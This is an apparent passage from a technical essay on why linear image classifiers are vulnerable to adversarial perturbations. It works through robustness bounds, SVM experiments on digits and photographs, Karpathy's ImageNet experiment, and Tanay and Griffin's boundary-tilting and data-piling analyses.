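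C₁(ε)√n · ρ_adv ≤ ρ_unif ≤ C₂(ε)√n · ρ_adv,

with C₁(ε) = 1/√(2 ln(2/ε)) and C₂(ε) = 1/√(1 − 12ε). Neither constant depends on the data or on n.

In the proof, noise of length η flips the label of an input at distance Δ from the boundary only when the noise's component along w, toward the boundary, is at least Δ, which is a fraction Δ/η of its length. For a random unit vector in n dimensions, the component along w exceeds t with probability at most 2exp(−t²n/2). Setting t = Δ/η and this bound equal to ε gives the lower bound, η = C₁(ε)√n·Δ. The upper bound follows because the same probability is at least (1/12)(1 − t²)ⁿ, which is why ε has to be below 1/12.

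For ε = 0.01 and n = 2,500, C₁ is about 0.31 and √n is 50, so f_lin tolerates random noise at least 15 times as long as its worst-case perturbation. A sharper form of the upper bound shows that the factor is below 35. In so many dimensions, the noise's component along w is close to normally distributed, which gives a factor of about 21. The worst-case perturbation has length 0.1 and changes each pixel by 0.002. To flip one label in a hundred, random noise has to be about 2.1 long, with a typical change of 0.04 per pixel.

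An attacker with only partial control over the perturbation can still exploit this gap. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) studies an attacker who can choose the worst perturbation only within a random m-dimensional subspace. For linear classifiers, the perturbation needed to cross the boundary is then about √(n/m) times the distance to it. If m is 1% of n, the factor is 10, whatever the size of the image. The paper extends the result to curved boundaries if the curvature is small enough at the scale of the perturbation. Nonlinear classifiers with nearly flat boundaries in high dimensions can therefore have the same gap between random and worst-case noise. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (2018) also obtains the √n factor for Gaussian noise and other kinds of uniform noise, for linear classifiers whose weight vector is chosen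 at random.

Some researchers see the gap as a reason to relax the robustness requirement. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, argues that training against the worst perturbation is too conservative and proposes robustness to most perturbations instead of all. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, studied this proposal for linear classifiers when each class is a Gaussian cloud. They found that the loss of ordinary accuracy vanishes as the dimension grows if the classifier may fail on a fixed share of the perturbations, however small, but remains if it must withstand all of them.

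That result makes sense when the perturbations are random, such as sensor noise. On the lines task, though, the wrong classifier would meet the relaxed standard. With 2,500 pixels, f_lin withstands at least 99% of perturbations of length 1.5, but it still ignores the orientation of the line. An attacker who knows the weights would use one of the perturbations that f_lin doesn't withstand.

### The bound for changes per pixel

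The proof of the ceiling works for the l-infinity norm after two substitutions. The distance from x to the boundary is now |f(x)|/‖w‖₁, and in place of the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality one uses Hölder's inequality, which says that w·v is at most ‖w‖₁ times the largest absolute entry of v. With equal classes and b = 0, the average l-infinity distance to the boundary is therefore at most

½ maxᵢ |m₁,ᵢ − m₋₁,ᵢ| + 2M_∞R,

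where i runs over the pixels and M_∞ is the largest absolute value that any pixel can take. The largest difference between the class means at a single pixel has replaced their Euclidean distance. A classifier reaches this ceiling at zero risk only if it puts all its weight on pixels where the difference is largest, with matching signs, so the nearest-centroid classifier is not generally the best one under this norm.

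On the lines task the means differ by 2a at every pixel, so the ceiling is a. The l1 norm of f_lin's weights is √n and its scores are ±a√n, so it reaches the ceiling under the max norm too. For 2,500 pixels a is 0.002, about half a brightness step of an 8-bit image. Goodfellow and colleagues worried about changes smaller than the precision of the image. Such changes can fool every accurate linear classifier on this task, but only because the classes themselves differ in brightness by about one step. By contrast, fooling f_quad on 2 by 2 images requires a change of ½ in each of two pixels. Every accurate linear classifier is vulnerable on the lines task under both norms.

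On other tasks the norm can matter, and Fawzi and colleagues discuss the choice in an appendix. They want a region around each input in which the true class cannot change, so that any change in the classifier's label there is an error. They dispute a 2015 lecture in which Goodfellow compared two candidate regions for handwritten digits. An l2 ball of radius 3.96 around a 3 also contains a natural 7, while changes of up to 3.96/28 ≈ 0.14 per pixel do not produce the class changes he had tried. Goodfellow concluded that the l-infinity norm was the better choice.

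Fawzi and colleagues reply that the comparison is unfair. The second region lies entirely inside the first and fills a vanishing fraction of its volume as n grows, so it contains fewer problematic images. They suggest comparing regions of equal volume, which would allow changes of about 0.3 per pixel instead of 0.14. They concede that the l-infinity norm probably still suits digits better, since the pixels are nearly all black or white.

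Fawzi and colleagues' counterexample is a set of drawings of a basketball, a football and an umbrella in which every pixel differs by less than 0.11 between any two images. An l-infinity ball of radius 0.11 around the basketball contains the other two objects, while an l2 ball of equal volume excludes them. They conclude that no norm is right for every task. The ceiling on robustness holds for any norm, because the same proof sets it at half the distance between the class means, measured in the norm that limits the attacker.

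## Digits and photographs: how the distance bound compares with measured robustness

In 2015 Fawzi and colleagues used handwritten digits and photographs to check whether the class means of real images lie close together, as they do on the lines task.

The digit task was to tell 4s from 5s in MNIST, with 2,000 training images and 1,000 test images, each shifted by a small random amount. The photograph task was to tell airplanes from automobiles in CIFAR-10, with 1,000 training images and 1,000 test images. The researchers scaled every image to a Euclidean length of 1, so a distance of 0.08 means a change whose length is 8% of the image's length.

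They trained a linear SVM and four SVMs with curved boundaries on each task. The polynomial SVMs compute their scores from products of two or three pixel values. The RBF (radial basis function) SVMs score an image by its similarity to individual training images. A smaller width parameter makes this similarity fade faster with distance, so the boundary can bend more. The researchers chose the regularisation strength by cross-validation, testing each setting on held-back training data.

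They then used a numerical search to estimate the average l2 distance from the training images to each boundary. The search can miss the shortest perturbation, so the true distances to the curved boundaries may be smaller than the estimates.

| SVM | Digits: test error | Digits: average distance | Photographs: test error | Photographs: average distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 7.0% | 0.08 | 21.3% | 0.04 |
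| Polynomial, degree 2 | 1% | 0.19 | 15.3% | 0.03 |
| Polynomial, degree 3 | 0.6% | 0.24 | 15% | 0.04 |
| RBF, width 1 | 1.1% | 0.16 | 16% | 0.04 |
| RBF, width 0.1 | 0.5% | 0.32 | 13.1% | 0.06 |

The linear SVM mislabelled 4.8% of its training digits and 14.5% of its training photographs. Its 93% test accuracy on digits is low for a linear classifier on MNIST. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) reports validation accuracies between 91% and 99% for linear SVMs on all 45 pairs of digits, but it used about 12,000 training images per pair and prepared the data differently.

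On average, a digit lies 0.72 from the nearest digit of the other class, and a photograph lies 0.39 from the nearest photograph of the other class. The linear SVM's boundary is therefore only about 11% of that distance away on the digits and 10% on the photographs. The boundary is half as far away on the photographs, but relative to the distance between the classes, the classifier did about equally badly on both tasks.

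Fawzi and colleagues call the linear SVM highly non-robust on the digits and describe the perturbation that fools it as hardly perceptible. The result is less clear by their own threshold, one-tenth of the distance between the classes, which is 0.072 for digits and 0.039 for photographs. The measured averages, 0.08 and 0.04, are close to these thresholds. The averages also don't show how many images lie much closer to the boundary. Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, recommend measuring the error over a range of perturbation sizes, even for linear classifiers.

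### The ceiling with the measured errors put in

Half the distance between the class means is 0.14 for the digits and 0.06 for the photographs. Fawzi and colleagues use these small numbers to explain why the linear SVM is unstable. But the numbers are upper bounds on robustness only for a classifier that makes no errors. For other classifiers, the theorem's bound has an additional term that grows with the risk R.

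Fawzi and colleagues don't calculate this term for their two tasks, but it can be calculated from their figures. Every image has length 1, so M = 1. R is the training error, because they measured the distances on the training images. If the classes are equally common and the classifier has no constant term, the ceiling is 0.14 + 2 × 0.048 for the digits and 0.06 + 2 × 0.145 for the photographs. The general form, which allows a constant term, has 4R in place of 2R.

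| | Digits | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Half the distance between the class means | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| Risk term without a constant term, 2R | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Ceiling without a constant term | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| Ceiling with a constant term | 0.33 | 0.64 |
| Measured average distance | 0.08 | 0.04 |

For the digits, the measured distance is about a third of the lower ceiling, and for the photographs it is about a ninth. The risk term makes up more than 80% of the lower ceiling for the photographs, so that ceiling is higher than the one for the digits, although the linear SVM is less robust on the photographs. The general ceiling of 0.64 is larger than the distance of 0.39 between a photograph and its nearest neighbour in the other class, so it excludes almost nothing. Unequal classes would raise it further, by 0.04 if the shares were 52% and 48%.

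The theorem therefore does not prove that these SVMs had to be vulnerable. Still, the distance between the means may be the main reason that they were. The proof of the ceiling replaces two quantities with their worst possible values. Without those replacements, and with equal classes, the average distance is exactly

ρ_adv = ½‖m₁ − m₋₁‖₂ cos θ + 2RD,

where θ is the deviation angle and D is the average distance from the mislabelled images to the boundary. The constant term cancels, so the formula holds with or without one. The lower ceiling sets D to 1, as if every mislabelled image lay a full image length on the wrong side of the boundary. This is very unlikely for an SVM, because its training penalises each error in proportion to how far the image lies on the wrong side.

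Suppose instead that the mislabelled images lie no farther from the boundary than the average image. Then 2RD is at most 0.008 for the digits and 0.012 for the photographs, and most of the measured distance must come from the means. The linear SVMs would reach roughly half to two-thirds of what the means allow, which corresponds to a deviation angle of very roughly 50 to 60 degrees. Even at an angle of zero, the means would contribute only 0.14 on the digits, less than a fifth of the distance between the classes.

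The theorem does restrict linear classifiers that fit every training image. If the two classes are equally common, the average distance for such a classifier cannot exceed 0.14 on the digits or 0.06 on the photographs. A classifier of this kind probably exists for the photographs, because a linear classifier can usually fit any labelling of 1,000 points in 3,072 dimensions (three colour values for each of 1,024 pixels). But both limits are above the thresholds of 0.072 and 0.039, so even here the theorem does not establish vulnerability by Fawzi and colleagues' criterion.

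### Random noise

The theorem on random noise matches the measurements much better. Fawzi and colleagues drew 500 random perturbations per image and found the length at which 1% changed the label. For the linear SVM, this length averaged 0.97 on the digits and 0.94 on the photographs, nearly the length of the image itself. The noise was about 12 times as long as the worst-case perturbation on the digits and 23.5 times as long on the photographs.

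The normal approximation used for the lines task predicts a factor of √n/2.33, because a normal variable exceeds its mean by more than 2.33 standard deviations 1% of the time. This gives 12.0 for the 784 pixels of a digit and 23.8 for the 3,072 values of a photograph. The polynomial SVMs had similar factors, between 10 and 12 on the digits and between 22 and 25 on the photographs, which suggests that their boundaries are also fairly flat near the images.

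### What the curved boundaries gained

On the digits, all four curved SVMs were more accurate and more robust than the linear one, with average distances two to four times as large. This supports the view of Fawzi and colleagues that adversarial instability comes from classifiers that are too inflexible for the task. There is little support for this view on the photographs, where the degree-2 SVM made fewer errors than the linear SVM but had a slightly smaller average distance, 0.03 against 0.04, and the most flexible SVM reached only 0.06.

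A classifier that gives every image the label of its nearest training image shows what average distances were achievable. It labels all the training images correctly (if no two identical ones have different labels), and each of them lies at least half as far from the boundary as from the nearest training image of the other class. Its average distance on the training images is therefore at least 0.36 for the digits and 0.195 for the photographs. The narrower RBF SVM, which also relies on similarity to individual training images, came close on the digits, with 0.32, but its average on the photographs was less than a third of 0.195.

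The photographs were thus far enough apart for a robust classifier of the training images to exist. But the nearest-image rule may label new photographs badly, so this doesn't show that the task has an accurate and robust solution. Linearity alone can't explain the result on the photographs, since the curved SVMs did about as badly. Fawzi and colleagues suggest using a still more flexible family of classifiers or finding a better way to train the nonlinear ones. They argue that better training could help because their ceiling for quadratic classifiers is 0.87 on the photographs. That is weak evidence, because 0.87 is more than twice the distance between the classes, and a ceiling that high would leave room for improvement on almost any task.

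In a later version of the paper, the same researchers compared neural networks of different sizes on all ten CIFAR-10 classes, keeping each network's error near 35%. Networks with two hidden layers were clearly more robust than networks with one, and a third layer added little. Making a one-layer network wider, which also adds flexibility, had barely any effect. None of the networks was robust in absolute terms.

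*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (2018) derives a limit on the robustness of any classifier, for images from a generator network trained on CIFAR-10. For at least a quarter of these images, a perturbation no longer than 0.1 times the image's length changes the label. Adversarial training made a network in that study much more robust, but its robustness was still about one-tenth of this limit. The limit is also more than twice the linear SVM's average of 0.04 on airplanes and automobiles, though the comparison is loose because the classes and images differ. The task itself may cause some of the weakness on photographs, but the proven limit is too high to explain most of it.

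### A linear classifier for a thousand kinds of photograph

Also in 2015, the computer-vision researcher Andrej Karpathy tried a much harder task in his blog post *Breaking Linear Classifiers on ImageNet*. ImageNet is a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. He shrank 1.2 million of them to 64 by 64 pixels and trained a linear classifier with a separate weight vector for each class, 12.3 million weights in all. The classifier predicts the class with the highest score. The best version was right for 3.0% of photographs, compared with 0.1% for guessing, and the correct class was among its five highest scores for about 10%.

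To make the classifier label any photograph a goldfish, Karpathy added a small multiple of the goldfish weights to the image. This raises the goldfish score quickly but isn't the smallest change that would work, since the shortest path from one class to another follows the difference between their weight vectors. He described the changes as imperceptible and showed example pictures, but didn't report the norms of the changes.

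He concluded that the linear functions inside deep networks make them vulnerable, and that deep learning offers "tangible hope for a solution" because it can also produce more complicated functions. His experiment shows that an image classifier with about 12,000 inputs and no hidden layers can be easy to fool. It is much weaker evidence about accurate linear classifiers, because the classifier mislabelled about 97% of the photographs before anyone altered them. Under the strict definition, an adversarial example has to start from an image the classifier labels correctly. Fawzi and colleagues' results on airplanes and automobiles give little reason to expect that a more complicated function will help by itself.

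Karpathy adds an example with ten coordinates and weights of 1 or −1. The input has a score of −3, which the classifier converts to a 5% probability of class 1. Moving every coordinate by 0.5 in the direction of its weight raises the score to 2 and the probability to 88%. The arithmetic is the same as in the linear explanation, but the change is not small here. It is more than a fifth of the coordinates' average size of 2.3, and even reaching the boundary takes 0.3 per coordinate. Tiny changes would be enough only if the number of coordinates grew much faster than the size of the score.

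In the ImageNet experiment, a strong penalty on large weights made the weights look smooth and forced an attacker to change the image noticeably, but accuracy fell to 1.6%. With a very weak penalty, accuracy was 2.8%, and altered images that looked the same as the originals received the wrong label with 100% confidence. Karpathy's intuition is that smaller weights force the attacker to change the image more. But shrinking all the weights and constants by the same factor lowers the classifier's confidence without moving any boundary, so the penalty must have changed the relative sizes of the weights, as the smoother patterns suggest.

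*Robust binary classification with the 01 loss* (2020) gives further evidence that a linear classifier's robustness depends on how it is trained. The 01 loss counts errors directly, whereas the usual losses of SVMs and logistic regression also depend on the size of the score. The researchers attacked each classifier without using its weights, by making adversarial examples for a substitute model they had trained. Linear classifiers trained with the 01 loss resisted these attacks better than those trained with the usual losses, though they had little advantage on data such as MNIST, where the classes are easy to separate. Training the 01-loss linear classifier on adversarial examples made it more robust on every dataset, including MNIST, without reducing its accuracy on unaltered images. An attacker who knows the weights could do more damage than these tests measured.

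## Half-black and half-white images: a linear classifier in 10,000 dimensions without adversarial examples

Tanay and Griffin's counterexample to the linear explanation is a classification task on images of 100 by 100 pixels, so n = 10,000. In both classes, each pixel in the left half takes a random value between 0 and 1. The right half is all black (value 0) in one class and all white (value 1) in the other.

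A linear SVM trained on 5,000 images of each class separated the training images perfectly and made no errors on new ones. Its weights were near zero over the left half of the image and nearly equal over the right half, so its score is in effect the brightness of the right half minus a constant.

The shortest perturbation that brings a half-black image to the boundary runs along the weight vector, so it raises all the right-half pixels together. The image reaches the boundary when its right half is mid-grey, and a person would also place that image between the two classes. Moving the same distance again turns the right half white, which makes the image a genuine member of the other class.

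The class means differ by 1 at each of 5,000 pixels, so the l2 distance between them is √5,000 ≈ 70.7. A linear classifier with a weight of 1 on every right-half pixel and a constant of −2,500 gives half-black images a score of −2,500 and half-white images a score of 2,500. Its weight vector has an l2 norm of 70.7 and an l1 norm of 5,000, so every image is 2,500/70.7 ≈ 35.4 from the boundary in the l2 norm and 2,500/5,000 = 0.5 in the l-infinity norm.

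These distances are nearly half the typical distance between two images of opposite classes, which is about 76 (their left halves differ too). The change of 0.25 per pixel that fooled logistic regression on 99% of the 3s and 7s would not flip any label here. Adding 0.01 to every pixel moves the score by 50, as the linear explanation predicts for 5,000 equal weights, but the score must change by 2,500 to reach the boundary.

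No classifier could do better. Each half-black image can be paired with the half-white image that has the same left half, which is 70.7 away. By the argument used for the lines task, the distances from the two images to the boundary of any error-free classifier add up to at most 70.7. The average distance therefore cannot exceed 35.4, or 0.5 in the l-infinity norm by the same argument, and the linear classifier reaches both limits.

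This refutes the linear explanation if it is read as claiming that every accurate linear classifier with high-dimensional inputs is vulnerable. As Tanay and Griffin point out, it also shows that the linear explanation gives no way to tell in advance which tasks are safe. In both this task and the lines task, the classes differ in brightness, but the class means are 70.7 apart here and were only 0.2 apart on the lines task.

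### Mirror images

Researchers usually demonstrate adversarial examples by picking a perturbation size at which the classifier mislabels 99% of the data. Tanay and Griffin object that this makes sense only for small perturbations, because nobody has said at what size the altered images stop being adversarial. They propose a condition that doesn't involve size.

Let c be the classifier's weight vector scaled to length 1, and let d(x) be the signed distance of an image x from the boundary, negative on one side and positive on the other. The nearest point on the boundary is x − d(x)c. The mirror image of x is

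m(x) = x − 2d(x)c,

which lies equally far away on the other side and gets the opposite score. If a classifier has no adversarial examples, they argue, the nearest point on the boundary must lie exactly between the classes. That point is halfway between x and m(x), so m(x) must belong to the other class. A classifier therefore has no adversarial examples exactly when the mirror images of each class make up the other class.

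The half-black images pass this test. Mirroring one through the boundary adds 1 to every right-half pixel and leaves the left half unchanged, which gives a random left half next to a white right half. This image belongs to the other class, because a class here includes every image that could occur, not just the 5,000 in the training set. The lines task fails the test. Mirroring a vertical line through the boundary of f_lin subtracts 2a from every pixel, which gives another vertical line, but with the brightness of the other class.

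The condition is very strict, and a classifier can fail it and still be hard to attack. Suppose the right-half pixels of the white class varied randomly between 0.9 and 1. The mirror images of that class would then have pixels scattered around 0 instead of exactly black, so the condition would fail, but an attacker would still have to change 5,000 pixels by nearly a half each. The condition can also hold when small changes are enough to reach the boundary. If the right halves were uniform greys of 0.495 and 0.505, the condition would hold, but a change of 0.005 per pixel would take any image to the boundary. By the strict definition this is not an adversarial example, because the change also moves the image to the edge of its true class, but the robust error at a size of 0.01 would be 100%.

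### Adversarial strength is an angle

Since hardly any real task meets the condition, Tanay and Griffin also define a measure of how badly a classifier fails it. Let i and j be the means of the two classes. The adversarial strength for the first class is

s = arctan( ‖j − m(i)‖₂ / ‖i − m(i)‖₂ ).

The numerator is the distance from the mirror image of the mean i to the other mean. The denominator is the distance from i to its mirror image, which is twice the distance from i to the boundary. The strength is zero if the mirror image lands exactly on the other mean, and it approaches a right angle as the boundary gets closer to i.

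If the boundary passes through the midpoint between the means, this strength equals the classifier's deviation angle δ. To see why, let the origin be that midpoint, L half the distance between the means, and u the unit vector from i to j. Then i = −Lu and j = Lu. The signed distance of i from the boundary is c·i = −L cos δ, so m(i) lies 2L cos δ from i in the direction of c.

Now consider the triangle with corners i, m(i) and j. Its angle at i is δ, because one side runs along c and the other along u. Those two sides have lengths 2L cos δ and 2L. By the law of cosines, the square of the third side is

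4L² cos² δ + 4L² − 8L² cos² δ = 4L² sin² δ.

The third side is therefore 2L sin δ long, the ratio in the definition is tan δ, and the strength is δ.

If the boundary does not pass through the midpoint, the adversarial examples of the two classes have different strengths. When the boundary lies a distance rL from the midpoint, the strength is arctan(√(sin² δ + r²)/(cos δ − r)) for the class whose mean is closer to the boundary. For the other class, the denominator is cos δ + r. The closer class can then have very strong adversarial examples even at a small deviation angle.

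Ordinary training can produce this situation. Carmichael and Marron (2017), in *Geometric Insights into Support Vector Machine Behavior using the KKT Conditions*, showed that when one class is larger and the regularisation is very strong, an SVM's weight vector points roughly from the mean of one class to the mean of the other, but the boundary moves past the smaller class. The SVM then gives every training point the label of the larger class, so it is useless even though its deviation angle is small.

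### The average distance as a product

Fawzi and colleagues bounded robustness by the distance between the class means, which is a property of the task. Tanay and Griffin measured it by an angle, which depends on the classifier that training produced. The exact formula from the lines task contains both. For a linear classifier that makes no errors on two equally common classes, it reads

ρ_adv = ½‖m₁ − m₋₁‖₂ cos δ.

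Tanay and Griffin derived the same expression in *A New Angle on L2 Regularization* for what they call the adversarial distance, an average in which the distances of misclassified inputs count as negative. When the classifier makes no errors, it equals the average distance of Fawzi and colleagues.

An accurate linear classifier can therefore be vulnerable for two reasons. The class means may be close together, in which case no choice of weights helps. Or the means may be far apart but the weight vector may be nearly perpendicular to the line between them, in which case another linear classifier would be more robust.

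### Tilting the boundary

The half-black task also has accurate linear classifiers that are vulnerable to adversarial examples. One such classifier starts with a weight of 1 on every right-half pixel, then adds 100 to half of those weights and subtracts 100 from the other half, in a chequerboard pattern. The right half of each image has a single brightness, so the additions and subtractions cancel, and every score stays at −2,500 or 2,500. But an attacker can raise each of the 2,500 pixels with a weight of 101 by 0.01, which is less than three brightness steps of an 8-bit image. That adds 2,525 to the score and changes the label of a half-black image. The changes to the weights reduce the average l2 distance to the boundary from 35.4 to 0.35 and increase the deviation angle from zero to 89.4 degrees.

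Tanay and Griffin call this mechanism boundary tilting. They split the weight vector into a part along some direction z and a part perpendicular to z, then turn the vector towards z. Let θ be the angle it has turned, so at θ = 0 the classifier does not use z. If the data do not vary along z, turning from θ₁ to θ₂ multiplies every score by cos θ₂/cos θ₁, provided that the constant term shrinks in the same proportion. No score changes sign, so no predicted label changes, but every point's distance to the boundary shrinks by that factor.

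In practice the data usually vary a little in every direction, and some labels do change. Tanay and Griffin give an exact formula for data that follow a normal distribution centred on the boundary, with variance v_z along z and variance v along the other direction. The share of labels that change is

(1/π) [ arctan(√(v_z/v) tan θ₂) − arctan(√(v_z/v) tan θ₁) ].

The formula comes from a two-dimensional argument. If the cloud of data were circular, two boundaries through its centre at an angle α to each other would give different labels only in two opposite wedges, which together hold a share α/π of the data. Stretching the z axis makes the flat cloud circular and changes a boundary's angle from θ to arctan(√(v_z/v) tan θ). The share of changed labels is the difference between two such stretched angles, divided by π.

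In the paper's worked example, v = 1 and v_z is one-millionth, so the square root is 0.001. The boundary tilts from 10% of a right angle (9 degrees) to 90% (81 degrees). Multiplying the tangents of these angles, 0.158 and 6.31, by 0.001 gives stretched angles of about 0.000158 and 0.00631 radians. Their difference is 0.00616, and dividing by π gives 0.00196, so the tilt changes about 0.2% of the labels.

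The first row of the table is this example. The other two rows extend the same calculation and show how much of the average distance to the boundary remains.

| Final tilt, as a share of a right angle | Labels that change | Average distance left |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.2% | 16% |
| 99% | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| 99.9% | 18% | 0.19% |

Tilting the boundary changes few labels until cos θ approaches 0.001, the ratio of the two standard deviations, and many after that. So how far the boundary can tilt without changing many labels depends on how little the data varies in its flattest directions.

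If z is at right angles to the weight vector of the nearest-centroid classifier, tilting a classifier towards z also brings its deviation angle closer to 90 degrees. Tanay and Griffin conclude that if the data have directions of low variance, every linear classifier has a tilted counterpart that performs the same or nearly the same and has arbitrarily strong adversarial examples. The existence of these classifiers gives no reason why training should choose one. The SVM trained on the clean half-black images didn't choose one, because an SVM keeps its weights as small as it can for a given fit, and adding the chequerboard pattern makes the weight vector about 100 times longer without improving any score.

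### Five per cent of random images

To make training tilt the boundary, Tanay and Griffin replaced 5% of the images in each class with images that were random in both halves. These images carry no information about their class, so any classifier mislabels half of them on average. The lowest possible error on new images is therefore 2.5%, which the nearest-centroid classifier achieves.

A soft-margin SVM, which tolerates some training images on the wrong side, mislabelled 2.2% of the training set. That is slightly below 2.5%, so the SVM had fitted a little of the noise. Its deviation angle was 0.032 of a right angle, or about 3 degrees, and its adversarial examples were very weak.

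The hard-margin SVM, which must classify every training image correctly, had a training error of zero and a deviation angle of 87.3 degrees, or 0.97 of a right angle. The perturbations that fooled it were barely visible, fine-grained patterns with no evident meaning. Tanay and Griffin note that these resemble the perturbations that fool GoogLeNet, even though this classifier is linear, and they suggest that adversarial examples for deep networks come from a nonlinear equivalent of tilting. The resemblance makes the idea worth testing, but patterns that look alike can have different causes.

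The cosine formula turns the angle into a distance. The random images pull each class mean slightly towards grey, so the average right-half pixel is 0.025 in one class and 0.975 in the other. The means therefore lie 0.95 × 70.7 ≈ 67.2 apart, and the hard-margin classifier's average distance to the boundary is

½ × 67.2 × cos 87.3° ≈ 1.6.

Because the reported angle is rounded, the true value could be from about 1.3 to 1.8. A perturbation of length 1.6 spread over 10,000 pixels changes each pixel by about 0.016, or four brightness steps of an 8-bit image.

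| Classifier | Half the distance between the means | Deviation angle | Average l2 distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| f_lin on the lines task | 0.1 | 0° | 0.1 |
| SVM on the half-black and half-white images | 35.4 | about 0° | 35.4 |
| The same weights plus the chequerboard | 35.4 | 89.4° | 0.35 |
| Soft-margin SVM with 5% random images | 33.6 | 2.9° | about 33.5 |
| Hard-margin SVM with 5% random images | 33.6 | 87.3° | about 1.6 |

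The soft-margin figure is approximate because that classifier mislabels some images, but those images lie so close to the boundary that the correction is tiny.

### Why the largest margin has a small average

The hard-margin SVM maximises the distance from the boundary to the nearest training image. The distances of the other images don't affect this objective, so the average distance can fall sharply while the minimum increases.

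A rough calculation reproduces the measured angle. Suppose the training set again held 5,000 images per class, with 500 random images across both classes. A random image typically lies within 0.3 of the nearest-centroid boundary, and about half of the random images are on the wrong side. The ordinary images are 35.4 away from the boundary. To get all 500 random images onto the correct side, the weight vector has to turn towards a direction that fits their individual noise.

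A value spread evenly between 0 and 1 has a variance of 1/12, so each random image differs from a uniform mid-grey one by a vector of length about √(10,000/12) ≈ 28.9. In so many dimensions, these 500 noise vectors are nearly at right angles to each other. The direction that best fits their labels is therefore roughly the sum of the vectors, each multiplied by its label (+1 or −1). Each random image lies about 28.9/√500 ≈ 1.3 from the mid-grey image along this direction, on the correct side.

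Tilting the boundary by an angle δ towards this direction puts the ordinary images about 35.4 cos δ from it and the random ones about 1.3 sin δ from it. The smaller distance is largest when the two are equal, at tan δ ≈ 27. The angle is then about 88 degrees, close to the 87.3 that Tanay and Griffin measured. So the random images, which are 5% of the total, determine where the boundary goes, and the other 95% end up almost as close to it as the random ones.

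This should barely reduce accuracy on new images. A new ordinary image lies about 1.7 from the tilted boundary, and its random left half typically changes that distance by less than 0.3, so the classifier nearly always labels it correctly. Any classifier mislabels new random images half the time. The two SVMs would probably have about the same test error, even though an attacker needs a perturbation about 20 times as long to fool one as to fool the other.

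The same thing can happen with far fewer dimensions. On the two-coordinate images in *A New Angle on L2 Regularization*, one noisy training point is enough to tilt the boundary strongly if nothing penalises large weights. With enough regularisation, the SVM misclassifies that point and the boundary stays where it was.

### Data piling

Statisticians had already found a similar effect in data with many coordinates and few examples, such as measurements of thousands of genes in a few dozen patients. *Distance Weighted Discrimination* (Marron and Todd, 2002) called it data piling. Many training points have exactly the same score, so they pile up when projected onto the weight vector.

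Marron and Todd drew 20 points from each of two classes in 39 dimensions. The points were normally distributed, and the classes differed only in the mean of the first coordinate, which was 2.2 in one and −2.2 in the other. The best weight vector therefore points along the first coordinate. They computed another direction, along which the training points of each class piled up almost at a single value. This looked like a perfect separation, but the direction was nearly at right angles to the best one. They explain that the piling depends on quirks of the training sample, which new data won't share. An SVM trained on the same points came much closer to the best direction, though many of the points also piled up at its margin.

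Ahn and Marron (2010), in *The maximal data piling direction for discrimination*, studied the directions along which each class projects to a single value. Of the infinitely many such directions, the maximal data piling direction puts the two values farthest apart. Carmichael and Marron then proved that the weight vector of a hard-margin SVM is always the maximal data piling direction of its support vectors, the training points that lie exactly on the margin. When 5% of the images are random, fitting those images forces the tilt, so the support vectors must include random images, and the weight vector depends on their noise.

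Carmichael and Marron also explain why the soft-margin SVM stays so close to the nearest-centroid classifier. An SVM's weight vector is a weighted sum of one class's training points minus a weighted sum of the other's, and no point can have a weight larger than the soft-margin parameter C. When C is small enough, the margin is wide enough to contain every training point, and every point has the full weight C. If the classes are equally large, the weight vector is then proportional to the difference between the class means.

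They give a threshold for each extreme. When C is below 2/(n₁D²), the weight vector is exactly that of the nearest-centroid classifier, where n₁ is the number of training points per class and D is the largest distance between points of opposite classes. When C is above 2/G², the SVM is exactly the hard-margin one, where G is the gap between the classes, or twice the margin. For the half-black images with 5% noise, these thresholds are near 7 × 10⁻⁸ and 0.3, based on the rough figures above. Both thresholds are conservative, so the SVM may already match the nearest-centroid classifier at some values of C above the first, and the hard-margin SVM at some values below the second. Still, over a very wide range of C, the angle can take any value from 0 to 87 degrees with the same data and family of classifiers.

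Tanay and Griffin note that their hard-margin result resembles data piling, and they later wrote that research on piling had inspired the boundary-tilting idea. Marron and Todd worried that piling makes a classifier less accurate on new data, whereas the tilted classifier of the half-black images should remain accurate but is easy to attack. Piling does not always reduce accuracy. In *Double data piling leads to perfect classification*, Chang, Ahn and Jung found directions along which independent test data also pile up, if the number of coordinates grows without limit while the number of training points stays fixed. *Optimal Test-Data Piling in HDLSS Classification with Covariance Heterogeneity* (2022) describes how to compute such directions from the training data with a modified discriminant rule.

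### How much an artificial task can prove

Tanay and Griffin concede that their problem is "very artificial" and may not convince readers on its own. But any exception refutes the universal reading, even an artificial one.

A more specific complaint is that the class depends on only one number, even though the images have 10,000 dimensions, because all 5,000 pixels in the right half have the same value. The score then grows in proportion to the number of pixels, as it did with the enlarged digits. The example therefore doesn't show that having many dimensions is harmless when the signal is spread thinly over pixels that vary independently.

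The artificial task also gives little evidence for or against the claim that the usual training methods produce vulnerable classifiers on realistic data. The SVM found the robust solution on clean images, but when 5% of the images were random, the result depended on the margin. Real data is needed to tell which case is closer to practice, and on handwritten digits the angle does depend heavily on C.

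### Whether the nearest-centroid classifier is really the safest

Adversarial strength is zero for the nearest-centroid classifier partly by definition. Tanay and Griffin prove that any linear classifier that meets the mirror condition must be the nearest-centroid one. When no classifier meets it, they only "consider" that the nearest-centroid classifier minimises the problem. The cosine formula partly supports this choice, since no other direction has a larger average signed distance. But on the lines task, f_lin is a nearest-centroid classifier with a strength of zero, and changing each pixel by half a brightness step fools it on images of 2,500 pixels. Adversarial strength is measured relative to the distance between the means, so it can be zero even when the means are too close together.

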